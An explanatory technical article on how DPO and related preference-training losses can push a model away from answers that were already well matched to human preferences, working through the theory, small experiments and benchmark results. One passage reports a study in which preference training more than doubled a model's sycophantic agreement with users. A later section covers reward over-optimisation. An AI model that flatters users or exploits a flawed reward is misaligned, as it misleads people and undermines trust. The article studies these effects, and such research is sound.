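# Why preference training on bad prompts can lower performance on good prompts

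## What does it mean for preference training to help some prompts and hurt others?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, and this stage adjusts it to give answers people like better. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for which is better. This usually raises the average quality of its answers, but the model may improve on questions it used to answer badly while getting worse at some it used to answer well.

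*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example. It describes a model with seven billion parameters that works through a problem in writing before it answers. After preference training on pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and many other areas, the model's score rose from 57.6% to 62.7% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, and from 67.8% to 75.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But its score fell from 94.4% to 92.4% on MATH, a set of easier mathematics problems, and from 77.9% to 75.9% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about its output.

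The drops are small but probably not noise in the testing. When the developers ran the tests three times on each of 14 models, MATH scores typically varied by about a quarter of a point (one standard deviation) and IFEval scores by about 0.9. That spread doesn't include variation between training runs, so a second run might have produced different scores. The pattern also differs across the model family. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, MATH did not fall (95.6% to 95.9%), but IFEval did, by 3.3 points in one table and 1.4 in another. IFEval rose slightly in the seven-billion-parameter chat model, which answers without long written reasoning.

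It is harder to say why the scores fell, because a benchmark score averages over many prompts and does not show which ones the model got worse on. The data could also be a cause. For each question, the developers took the preferred answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected answer from a very weak one, Qwen 3 0.6B. The two models score 80.3% and 11.2% on AIME 2024, but 87.4% and 62.3% on IFEval. The paired answers therefore probably differed much more in mathematics than in instruction following, which may partly explain why IFEval fell, though not why MATH did. The choice of pairs also mattered in a related case. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with users to please them) more than doubled during preference training. Training only on pairs from a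 GPT judge gave a lower rate than training only on strong-against-weak pairs.

### From comparisons to a training loss

A *prompt* is the text a user gives the model, and a *response* is the text the model returns. The model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. This distribution over responses y for each prompt x is the model's *policy*, written π(y|x). The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model's policy before preference training. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

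Most methods assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score, its reward r(x, y). The chance that people prefer response a to response b is then

P(a beats b | x) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the two responses. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the coffee answer. Its reward must then exceed that of tea by log(60/40), or about 0.41. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to both rewards leaves every preference as it was.

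Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

(expected reward of π's responses) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's responses. The penalty strength λ, which many papers call β, sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

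This objective has an exact solution. At each prompt the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this distribution π_r. A line of algebra turns the objective at prompt x into λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy has no influence on the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the maximum lies at π = π_r.

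In the drink example, if the reference policy suggests coffee half the time, the best policy suggests it 51% of the time with λ = 10, 60% with λ = 1, and 98% with λ = 0.1. At λ = 1, this matches the share of people who prefer coffee. A large λ keeps the policy close to the reference. As λ shrinks towards zero, the probability of the most preferred response approaches 100%, even if a large minority would have chosen another.

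Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the method of Rafailov and colleagues for reaching the same optimum without a separate reward model. The trick is to run the solution backwards and write the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

Z(x) is very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. What is left is λ times the *margin*: the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, measured relative to the same difference under the reference policy. Fitting the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood then means minimising, on average over the pairs,

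DPO loss = −log σ(λ · margin).

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−λ · margin). A pair gets a large weight if the policy ranks it wrongly and a small weight if the policy already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Training starts from the reference policy, so every margin starts at zero and every pair starts with a weight of one half.

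*GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, reports that developers commonly set λ near 0.1 in DPO. In its tests, ordinary DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated quickly below that. The λ values in the drink example do not transfer neatly to a real run, because the simple account of λ assumes that the data show how preferences divide. Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, with one verdict. The observed preference is then 100% to 0%, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, for any λ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exact minimum of the loss then does not depend on the reference policy. If DPO models still stay near their reference in practice, it is because of things like early stopping.

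DPO is also usually *offline*, meaning it trains on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. In the original recipe those responses come from the reference policy, but public datasets often take them from other models, as Olmo's developers did with the two Qwen models. *Online* training keeps drawing new responses from the model as it changes. RLHF in its original form is online, with the reward model scoring each new response. Developers can also run DPO online by collecting new pairs during training.

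### Good prompts and bad prompts

Hu and colleagues turn the loose idea of "questions that the model already answers well" into a definition. They start from an ideal policy, π*, which gives responses in proportion to how strongly people prefer them. For any two responses,

π*(a|x) / [π*(a|x) + π*(b|x)] = P(a beats b | x).

The policy π* is called BT-optimal, after Bradley and Terry, or, more plainly, "preference-matching", following Xiao and colleagues. If 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, this policy suggests coffee one and a half times as often as tea. A prompt is *good* if the reference policy already equals π* on it, and *bad* if the reference policy is far from π*.

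In a small experiment, the same researchers use one good prompt and one bad prompt, each with three possible responses. On the good prompt, the reference policy matches the ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On the bad prompt, the ideal probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but the reference policy gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so it produces the third response half as often as it should.

A prompt is "bad" here if the reference policy responds to it poorly, whether or not the request is harmful. A request for help with a bomb is a good prompt if the reference policy already declines it in the way people want, and a request for a soup recipe is a bad one if the recipe it gives is poor. A different reference policy would therefore divide the same prompts differently.

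The definition is also very demanding. No real model matches human preferences exactly on any open-ended question, so in practice a good prompt can only be one where the reference policy comes close. Which policies count as good also depends on the choice of ideal. An earlier version of the work, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), defined BT-optimal policies more loosely, requiring only that the response people prefer be the more probable of the two. On the first prompt, a policy of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 would meet that standard as well as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 does, though it clearly departs from the later one.

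Researchers who sort real prompts tend to use measures that differ from Hu and colleagues' definition of a bad prompt. For instance, *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) treats a prompt as difficult when the model's sampled responses get a low average score from a reward model. Such a prompt need not be bad by Hu and colleagues' definition, because every available answer to a hard question may score poorly, including those of a policy that matches preferences perfectly. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also can't show that one prompt's rewards are lower than another's, because they determine the rewards only up to a constant for that prompt.

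### Three ways for a good prompt to get worse

One way to measure damage on a good prompt is the model's distance from the preference-matching policy. A good prompt starts at distance zero, so any movement is a loss. This measure makes sense because the proportions of a model's answers can carry information. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to the menu. If the model always names the majority's favourite, the chain can't tell whether customers split 90 to 10 or 51 to 49.

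Another test is whether expected reward, the average score of the model's responses, fell. The last test is *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which human or machine judges prefer the trained model's answer to one from the reference policy or another baseline. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often a model gives each response. They also show that DPO's loss can improve without win rate improving.

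Whether training hurts performance on a good prompt can depend on which of these measures we use. Suppose training on the good prompt above, with its probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, moves all the probability to the first response. The model is then much worse as measured by distance from the preference-matching policy. But its expected reward is higher, because it now always gives the most preferred response. Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model would also prefer its responses to the reference policy's in about 59% of comparisons.

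Expected reward and win rate can also diverge. Zhang and Ranganath note that average reward is a form of win rate if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but real preferences may not fit that model. For example, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but they may not. Even when the model holds, the two measures weigh very bad answers differently. Suppose a policy's answers score one unit of reward above the usual answers 95% of the time and 30 units below them the other 5%. The policy would win about 69% of comparisons, but its average reward would be lower than that of the usual answers.

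Machine judges add another complication because they may favour long answers. Hu and colleagues compared DPO with their own method on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rates were nearly equal, at 14.62% for DPO and 14.64% for their method. After correcting for length, the rates were 16.71% and 20.32%.

Whichever measure is used, there are two possible explanations for a good prompt getting worse while a bad one improves, and both could apply in an ordinary training run. The exact solution above treats every prompt separately. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this assumes a policy flexible enough to fit any distribution at any prompt. The first explanation, which applies even to such a policy, is that the training loss uses the same penalty strength for every prompt, whether or not the reference policy already answers it well. The second is that a real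 model produces all its answers from one set of weights, so a training step that improves the answer to one prompt can change the answer to another.

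## Why does DPO move a model away from answers that were already right?

The DPO loss depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The margin starts at zero on every prompt, whether the reference policy answers it well or badly, and the loss falls as the margin grows to match the preferences in the data. So even when the reference policy already gives its answers in the right proportions, moving away from those proportions lowers the loss.

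Hu and colleagues proved a theorem about this effect that covers DPO and a family of similar losses. The simplest case, DPO on a prompt with two possible responses, can be solved exactly with little mathematics.

### DPO with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a and b, and a share p of people prefer a. With many comparisons in the data, the average DPO loss on this prompt is

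−p · log σ(λm) − (1 − p) · log σ(−λm),

where m is the margin of a over b. The first term comes from people who prefer a. The second comes from people who prefer b, for whom the margin has the opposite sign. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(λm) = p, so the best margin is

m = (1/λ) · log[p/(1 − p)].

The margin is the log of the trained policy's odds of a over b, minus the log of the reference policy's odds. At the minimum, therefore,

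trained odds = reference odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/λ).

The problem arises because the multiplier on the right depends on p and λ but not on the reference policy. Under the preference-matching policy, the odds of a over b are p/(1 − p). A reference policy with much lower odds needs a large multiplier to match them, and one that already matches them needs a multiplier of exactly 1, but DPO applies the same multiplier to both.

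If p = 0.8, the right odds for response a are 4 to 1. The reference policy already gives a 80% of the time on the good prompt, but only 50% of the time on the bad prompt, or odds of 1 to 1. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of a by 4 on both prompts. On the bad prompt, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, which is right, but on the good prompt they rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or 94%, which is too high.

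| Penalty strength λ | Multiplier | Good prompt (starts at 80%) | Bad prompt (starts at 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 82% | 53% |
| 1 | 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

A λ of 10 nearly preserves the good prompt, but it also leaves the bad prompt almost where it was. Jang, Kim and colleagues argue in *IRPO* that holding the policy close to the reference gives poor results where the reference policy itself is poor. A λ of 0.1 moves both prompts almost to 100%. The bad prompt improves a little, from 30 points too low to 20 points too high, but the good prompt also ends up 20 points too high.

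Real training runs usually stop well before the minimum, but the margins on the two prompts are still equal when they do. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response to each prompt, and the two prompts appear equally often. The update to each margin then depends only on p, λ and the margin itself, so the two margins, which start equal, stay equal throughout training. If training stops when the odds have doubled, the bad prompt has gone from 50% to 67% and the good prompt from 80% to 89%.

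The effect of DPO on a bad prompt also depends on how often the reference policy already gives a. If it gives a only 20% of the time, DPO with λ = 1 raises this to 50%, which is much better but still too low. If it gives a 95% of the time, it already overstates how much people prefer a, and DPO raises the figure further, to almost 99%. The multiplier is above 1 whenever most people prefer a, so no choice of λ can lower an overconfident policy's probability of a. Some bad prompts therefore get worse for the same reason that good ones do.

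How far the model drifts on a good prompt also depends on how divided people are. Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the reference policy already suggests coffee 60% of the time. DPO raises this to 69% with λ = 1 and to 99% with λ = 0.1. If both figures were 95% instead, DPO could raise the model's rate by at most five points. When λ is small, the model therefore drifts most on prompts where people lean only moderately to one side.

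DPO inherits this behaviour from the RLHF objective, whose exact solution has the same form. At the reference policy, the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero, so a very small step away adds almost no penalty. If one response has a higher reward than the other, a step towards it raises the expected reward in proportion to the size of the step. A small enough step therefore improves the objective, even when the reference policy already matches preferences perfectly. Whether a move from 80% to 94% makes the model worse depends on the measure of quality.

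### What happens without the bad prompt

If the policy can set its answers to each prompt independently, the good prompt's drift in the table does not depend on the bad prompt's improvement. The total loss is an average of separate terms, one for each prompt, so training minimises each term on its own. With λ = 1, the good prompt would still drift from 80% to 94% if the bad prompt were deleted from the data. Deleting the good prompt instead would leave the bad prompt's improvement unchanged, and the policy would keep its original answers to the good prompt because nothing in the loss would move them.

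Developers choose one λ for both prompts. If they could use λ = 1 on the bad prompt and a very large λ on the good one, both would end at or very near 80%. But any single λ that moves the model on the bad prompt also moves it on the good one.

*From Implicit Rewards to Explicit Objectives for Human Preference Alignment*, a university course report by Kim, Sakanaveeti and Dimou, instead explains Hu and colleagues' proof in terms of shared parameters. In its account, updates for the bad prompts also shift the model on the good prompts, and training settles on a compromise. But the proof contains no shared parameters, and the calculation above shows that the drift remains when the bad prompts are removed, so sharing is not the cause. Cross-prompt interference may well occur in real models, but neither the theorem nor this example is evidence for it.

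The usual way of choosing λ, by average score, can hide drift on good prompts. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b, at several penalty strengths. A weaker penalty generally raised their scores on AlpacaEval 2, up to a point. *GAW-PO* similarly compares values of λ by the average score over 11 benchmarks. The value with the best average can still make the model drift on good prompts, as long as the model gains more on bad ones.

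### The theorem

The theorem covers every loss that averages the following quantity over preference pairs:

ψ( μ[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − μ[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)], λ ).

Here μ is any increasing function, applied to the ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference policy's. The function ψ turns the difference inside the brackets, u, into a loss. It must be differentiable and *quasi-convex*, which means that it never falls again once it has started to rise. Hu and colleagues call this family quasi-convex preference optimisation, or QPO. Its main members differ only in μ and ψ.

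| Method | μ | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | logarithm | −log σ(λu) |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | logarithm | (u − 1/(2λ))² |
| Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) | logarithm | any convex function |
| f-DPO | derivative of the function that defines another divergence | −log σ(λu) |

IPO trains each margin towards a fixed value instead of rewarding ever larger margins. The f-DPO methods replace the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with another measure of distance between policies. The family doesn't include some well-known methods, such as SimPO, which drops the reference policy, and KTO, which trains on single responses marked good or bad.

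The theorem concerns the policy that minimises such a loss, for any fixed choice of ψ, μ and λ. If that policy is closer than the reference policy to the preference-matching policy on the bad prompts, then it cannot match the preference-matching policy on all the good prompts. The formal version places four conditions on the data:

1. Every prompt is either good or bad, and none is both.
2. The data for each prompt compare a single pair of responses.
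3. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and neither response in a pair wins every time. In other words, p lies strictly between 0 and 1.
4. At least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same p.

The proof starts by splitting the loss into one term per prompt, just as in the two-response example. For a prompt with preference share p, the term is

p · ψ(u, λ) + (1 − p) · ψ(−u, λ),

and u equals zero when the policy has not moved from the reference. Now take the good prompt and the bad prompt that share the same p. To improve the bad prompt, the policy must move, so the lowest point of its term has to lie away from u = 0. To preserve the good prompt, the policy must stay put, so the lowest point of its term has to lie at u = 0. But the two terms are the same function of u, because p, ψ and λ are the same in both. One function cannot have its lowest point both at zero and away from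 zero, so no loss in the family can do both jobs.

Minimising IPO's loss on a two-response prompt gives u = (2p − 1)/(2λ). With p = 0.8 and λ = 1, the multiplier on the odds is about 1.35, which takes the bad prompt from 50% to 57% and the good one from 80% to 84%. Both prompts move less than under DPO. Lowering λ to about 0.22 brings the bad prompt to 80%, but the good prompt then reaches 94%, as it did under DPO. The same holds for every loss in the family that uses the logarithm, since a setting that multiplies one prompt's odds by 4 does the same to the other's. Changing the shape of ψ changes which λ developers need, but not how far the good prompt moves when the bad one improves by a given amount.

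### How far the proof reaches

The theorem guarantees some drift but gives no minimum size. For DPO, the formula for the odds gives the size. It also shows that the fourth condition matters less for DPO than for the family as a whole, because a good prompt drifts whenever its two responses are not exactly tied.

Some version of the fourth condition is still necessary. Hu and colleagues left it out of the first version of the paper, in July 2024, although the proof relied on it by treating the two preference shares as equal. Without it, the theorem has a counterexample. Suppose people are evenly split on the only good prompt, and 80% prefer answer a on the only bad one, where the reference policy gives that answer half the time. With λ = 1, DPO raises the probability of a on the bad prompt to exactly 80% and leaves the probabilities on the good prompt unchanged.

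The proof also assumes that each term has a single lowest point. Quasi-convexity, which the proof never uses, does not guarantee this. The assumption holds for DPO and IPO for any p between 0 and 1. If a loss is flat at the bottom, two prompts could settle at different points on the flat stretch, and one of those points might be zero.

A more practical gap is that the argument assumes one pair per prompt. The step from "the policy has moved" to "u is not zero" works if the two responses in the pair are the only ones the model can give, but a language model can give countless others. The DPO loss sets the odds between the two compared responses, but not their total probability. A policy could therefore improve on a bad prompt by moving probability to or from responses outside the pair, with u still at zero. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better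 Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, make the related point that the DPO loss may have several minimisers, only one of which has the intended relation to the true reward. In practice, the starting point and the optimiser then help determine where training ends. DPO still changes the policy on the good prompt, however, because it shifts the odds between the two compared responses.

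Hu and colleagues say that the one-pair condition can be relaxed, and for DPO this is easy to see. If the data compare all the responses to a prompt, directly or through chains of comparisons, the minimiser is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · π*(y|x)^(1/λ),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". On a good prompt, π_ref equals π*, so the trained policy is proportional to π* raised to the power 1 + 1/λ. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. The result equals π* only if people like all the responses equally.

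Finally, the theorem assumes the policy can take any value at any prompt. The 2024 paper tests this assumption by training a three-response policy with an added penalty on the size of its probabilities. Without the penalty, DPO and RLHF with the true reward produced nearly the same policy, as the formula implies. As the penalty grew, the two policies became very different. The formula is therefore reliable for an unconstrained policy trained to convergence, but only a guide for a large model that sees each pair once or twice.

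### Ties and single labels

Two kinds of data behave differently from the example. The first is an even split, where as many comparisons favour a as favour b (p = 1/2). These comparisons push the odds equally in opposite directions, so the multiplier on the odds is 1 for every λ and the DPO minimiser keeps the reference policy's odds.

This keeps the policy right on a good prompt, but it also means that DPO cannot correct the policy on a bad one. Suppose people like *a* and *b* equally, but the reference policy gives *a* 75% of the time and *b* 25%. The right share for each is 50%, and the preference data show this even split, which is enough information to correct the mistake. But DPO leaves the policy at the reference when preferences are evenly split, so *a* stays at 75% whatever the value of λ.

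The other case is a dataset with one pair and one label per prompt. Then p is 1 for whichever response the annotator chose. This breaks the third condition of the theorem, and the DPO minimiser does not depend on the reference policy.

For a good prompt, this is worse than the drift in the table. Suppose that 80% of people prefer a and the reference policy gives a 80% of the time, but the data contain only one randomly chosen person's preference. There is an 80% chance that this person prefers a, in which case training pushes the policy towards always giving a. Otherwise, the person prefers b, and training pushes the policy towards never giving a, even though most people prefer it.

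The f-DPO methods have the same weakness. IPO does not, because it trains the margin towards a finite value, so the reference policy keeps some influence. IPO still changes the model's answers on the good prompt, though. With a single label and λ = 1, it multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 1.65. The probability of a on the good prompt then moves from 80% to 87% if the annotator chose a, and to 71% if the annotator chose b.

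### The two-prompt experiment

To test the theorem, Hu and colleagues trained policies on the two prompts described earlier, each with three possible responses. The good and bad prompts appeared equally often. The data compared all pairs of responses, and the researchers drew preferences from the ideal probabilities. They trained with DPO, IPO, one version of f-DPO and their own proposed loss, tried a range of λ for each, and ran training until the policy stopped changing.

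The model in this experiment is a table of six numbers, three for each prompt. Changing the numbers for one prompt doesn't affect the other, so any drift on the good prompt must come from the loss, not from interference between prompts.

At λ = 1, the formula for the DPO minimiser multiplies the reference probabilities by the ideal ones, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

| Prompt | Ideal probabilities | Reference policy | DPO minimiser at λ = 1 |
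|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| Bad | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.11, 0.22 |

We can compare these policies by *total variation*, the amount of probability that would have to move between responses to turn one distribution into the other. DPO increases the distance from the ideal on both prompts, from 0 to 0.18 on the good prompt, as expected from the theorem, and from 0.20 to 0.27 on the bad prompt.

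The three pairs on the bad prompt show why:

- People prefer the first response to the second by 2 to 1. The reference policy already overstates this at 3 to 1, and DPO doubles it to 6 to 1.
- People are evenly split between the first response and the third. The reference policy gives the first three times as often, and DPO leaves this error in place.
- People prefer the third response to the second by 2 to 1. The reference policy gives them equally often, and DPO corrects this exactly.

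Overall, DPO takes probability from the second response, which had the right amount, and divides it between the other two in the same wrong ratio as before. DPO does not beat the reference policy on this prompt at any λ. A very large λ leaves the policy at the reference, with a distance of 0.20. As λ falls, the distance grows steadily towards 0.35, where the policy gives the first response 75% of the time, the third 25% of the time and the second never. DPO also fails to beat the reference when distance is measured by the KL divergence of the trained policy from the ideal one. IPO and f-DPO also treat the two tied responses alike, so they keep the ratio of 3 to 1 and fail in the same way.

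Hu and colleagues plot the distance from the ideal policy against λ for each prompt. On the good prompt, they report that the existing methods move further from the ideal policy as λ falls, which agrees with the calculation. On the bad prompt, a dashed line marks the reference policy's distance, and a method improves on the reference only where its curve lies below that line. By the calculation above, DPO's curve cannot fall below it. Kim and colleagues nonetheless read the plot as showing that the existing methods trade worse performance on the good prompt for better performance on the bad one.

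Hu and colleagues say the results directly agree with the theorem. The results do support the claim that no existing method can preserve the good prompt while improving the bad one. But the theorem describes what must happen to good prompts if the bad prompts improve, and under DPO this bad prompt never does. The experiment therefore shows the drift but not the trade-off. It also can't show how large the drift would be in a language model, which shares its parameters across prompts and usually trains on far fewer comparisons per prompt.

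Another experiment in the same paper uses a bad prompt with the same ideal probabilities as the good prompt in the table (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), so people's preferences are identical on the two. The reference policy is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which is again at a distance of 0.20 from the ideal. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with a λ of 0.00001, and DPO put all the probability on the first response. With λ = 1, the formula gives 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05, which reduces the bad prompt's distance to 0.05, but the same λ raises the good prompt's distance from 0 to 0.18. A λ of 4 limits the good prompt's drift to about 0.05, but the bad prompt then improves only to 0.14.

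## Is a model that drifts in this way actually worse?

By the standard of the RLHF objective, the drift is an improvement. That objective scores a policy by its expected reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy pays no penalty, so its score is simply its expected reward. The optimal policy, π_r, must score at least as high, or it would not be optimal. At every prompt, therefore,

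expected reward of π_r ≥ expected reward of π_ref + λ · KL(π_r ‖ π_ref).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the optimum never has a lower expected reward than the reference policy on any prompt, good or bad. The exact solution also gives the size of the gain. Writing the reward in terms of the policy, averaging it under π_r and under π_ref, and subtracting one average from the other leaves

gain in expected reward = λ · [KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_r)].

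In the two-response example with λ = 1, the probability of the higher-reward response to the good prompt drifts from 80% to 94%, which raises expected reward by about 0.20. The inequality alone guarantees a rise of at least 0.08. Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the trained model's answers to the reference policy's in about 54% of comparisons. So if the reward is right, the drift makes the model worse only if the goal was to keep the original 80–20 mix.

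The guarantee holds only if the policy can set its answers to each prompt separately and reaches the optimum, and if the data record how preferences divide. With a single label per prompt, DPO pushes the policy towards whichever answer the annotator chose on the good prompt. Expected reward then rises on four out of five such prompts and falls on the other. The fall is four times as large as each rise, so the average over many prompts does not change.

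### The case for keeping the mix

Suppose a user asks the question once, and the model knows nothing about the user's taste. If the model answers *a* 80% of the time, it matches the user's preference 68% of the time. If it answers *a* 94% of the time, it matches 76% of the time, and if it always answered *a*, it would match 80% of the time. The drift therefore helps on average in this case, but it hurts the fifth of users who prefer *b*. They get their answer 6% of the time instead of 20%, while the four-fifths who prefer *a* get theirs 94% of the time instead of 80%.

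Xiao and colleagues consider this loss of minority preferences a fairness problem. They cite two earlier studies in which trained annotators disagreed with each other or with researchers on 37% and 23% of comparisons. Two people chosen at random from a population split 80–20 would disagree 32% of the time, so a split like the one in the example is probably common. But some of the measured disagreement must come from carelessness, and there is no reason to train a model to reproduce people's mistakes.

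Variety also has practical uses. Someone who asks for ten story ideas doesn't want the same idea ten times, and a developer who samples several answers to keep the best one gains nothing if they are all alike.

None of this applies to a question with one correct answer. If 80% of annotators pick the correct solution to an equation and 20% pick a wrong one, the preference-matching policy gives the wrong solution one time in five, so raising the probability of the correct solution from 80% to 94% is an improvement. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for preference matching only where the answer depends on opinion or taste, but Hu and colleagues' definition of a good prompt is not limited to such questions.

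Preference matching can also go wrong on open-ended prompts if we take it literally, because it gives every possible response some probability, and nearly all possible strings of text are nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, to match preferences over all responses, it stopped producing natural sentences. Its perplexity (lower generally means better text) was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. The researchers had to restrict the matching to meaningful responses.

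Hu and colleagues defend the mix with a different example, in which people like two responses, the first very slightly more than the second, and strongly dislike a third. The ideal policy would give the first two about equally often and avoid the third, whereas a policy that only maximises reward would always give the first. They accept that this may sometimes be desirable, but not for a model meant to produce varied answers.

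The example is less worrying for DPO when worked through with numbers. Suppose the ideal probabilities are 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03, and the reference policy already matches them. Always giving the first response raises expected reward by about 0.09, but nearly nine-tenths of that gain comes from dropping the third response. Dropping the second adds almost nothing, and with enough data DPO mostly keeps it. DPO's minimiser gives the first two responses 51% and 49% of the time at λ = 1, and 56% and 44% at λ = 0.1. The first response reaches 89% only at about λ = 0.01. The collapse that Hu and colleagues describe therefore needs a λ well below the usual 0.1, though a 60–40 or 80–20 split collapses at a much higher λ.

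### Does DPO make answers less varied in practice?

Hu and colleagues measured the variety of answers on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a public set of conversations with human preference labels. For each test prompt, they drew 25 responses from a model trained with DPO and from models trained with two versions of their own method, EXPO. They used several measures of variety. Normalised entropy reflects how spread out the model's probabilities are, adjusted for length. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 give the share of words and of two-word sequences that are not repeats.

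| Measure | DPO | EXPO, compositional version | EXPO, regression version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

All the measures favour EXPO, but the differences are mostly modest and have no error bars. Entropy is 6% to 9% higher than under DPO, and self-BLEU is 3% to 5% lower. Even the most varied of the three models gives 25 answers that overlap heavily. The distinct-1 scores differ more, by 28% to 39%, but that measure tends to fall as responses get longer, and the comparison does not include response lengths.

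The comparison also leaves out the reference policy, so we can't tell whether DPO reduced variety at all, or by how much. The methods used different penalty strengths (0.1 for DPO, 0.05 and 0.2 for EXPO), and λ plays a different role in each loss, so part of the gap may only reflect how far each run moved the model. A model can also raise its entropy by giving more kinds of bad answers, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean a better match to preferences. The measurements fit the claim that DPO narrows the mix of answers, but they are weak evidence for it.

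### When the reward is wrong

A stronger reason to worry about performance on good prompts is that the inequality applies to the learned reward, which may differ from what people want. If the learned reward overrates some responses, training makes them more likely, and true quality can fall while the learned reward rises.

A good prompt is more exposed to such errors than a bad one. In the two-response example, the better response, a, starts at 80% on the good prompt, so its probability can rise by at most 20 points but fall by as many as 80. On the bad prompt, it starts at 50% and can move 50 points either way. If the learned reward is correct on some prompts and exactly reversed on others, then with λ = 1 a correct reward raises that probability by 14 points on the good prompt and 30 on the bad one, while a reversed reward lowers it by 30 on both. For training to help on average, the reward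 must therefore be correct on more than 68% of good prompts but only 50% of bad ones. With λ = 0.1, the threshold for good prompts rises to about 80%. Real errors are rarely this simple, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on the details, because the better the model already is on a prompt, the less it can gain from further movement.

Too much optimisation against an imperfect reward can lower the true reward, a problem researchers call *reward over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels, optimised against that second model, and tracked the gold score.

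DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method that stops training on a pair once the margin between its two responses is large enough), each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts.

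As the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. DPO and SLiC produced a similar pattern with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's data. Win rate under DPO and SLiC also had little or no relation to how accurately the trained policy ranked the preference pairs, so developers who tracked only that accuracy could miss the decline.

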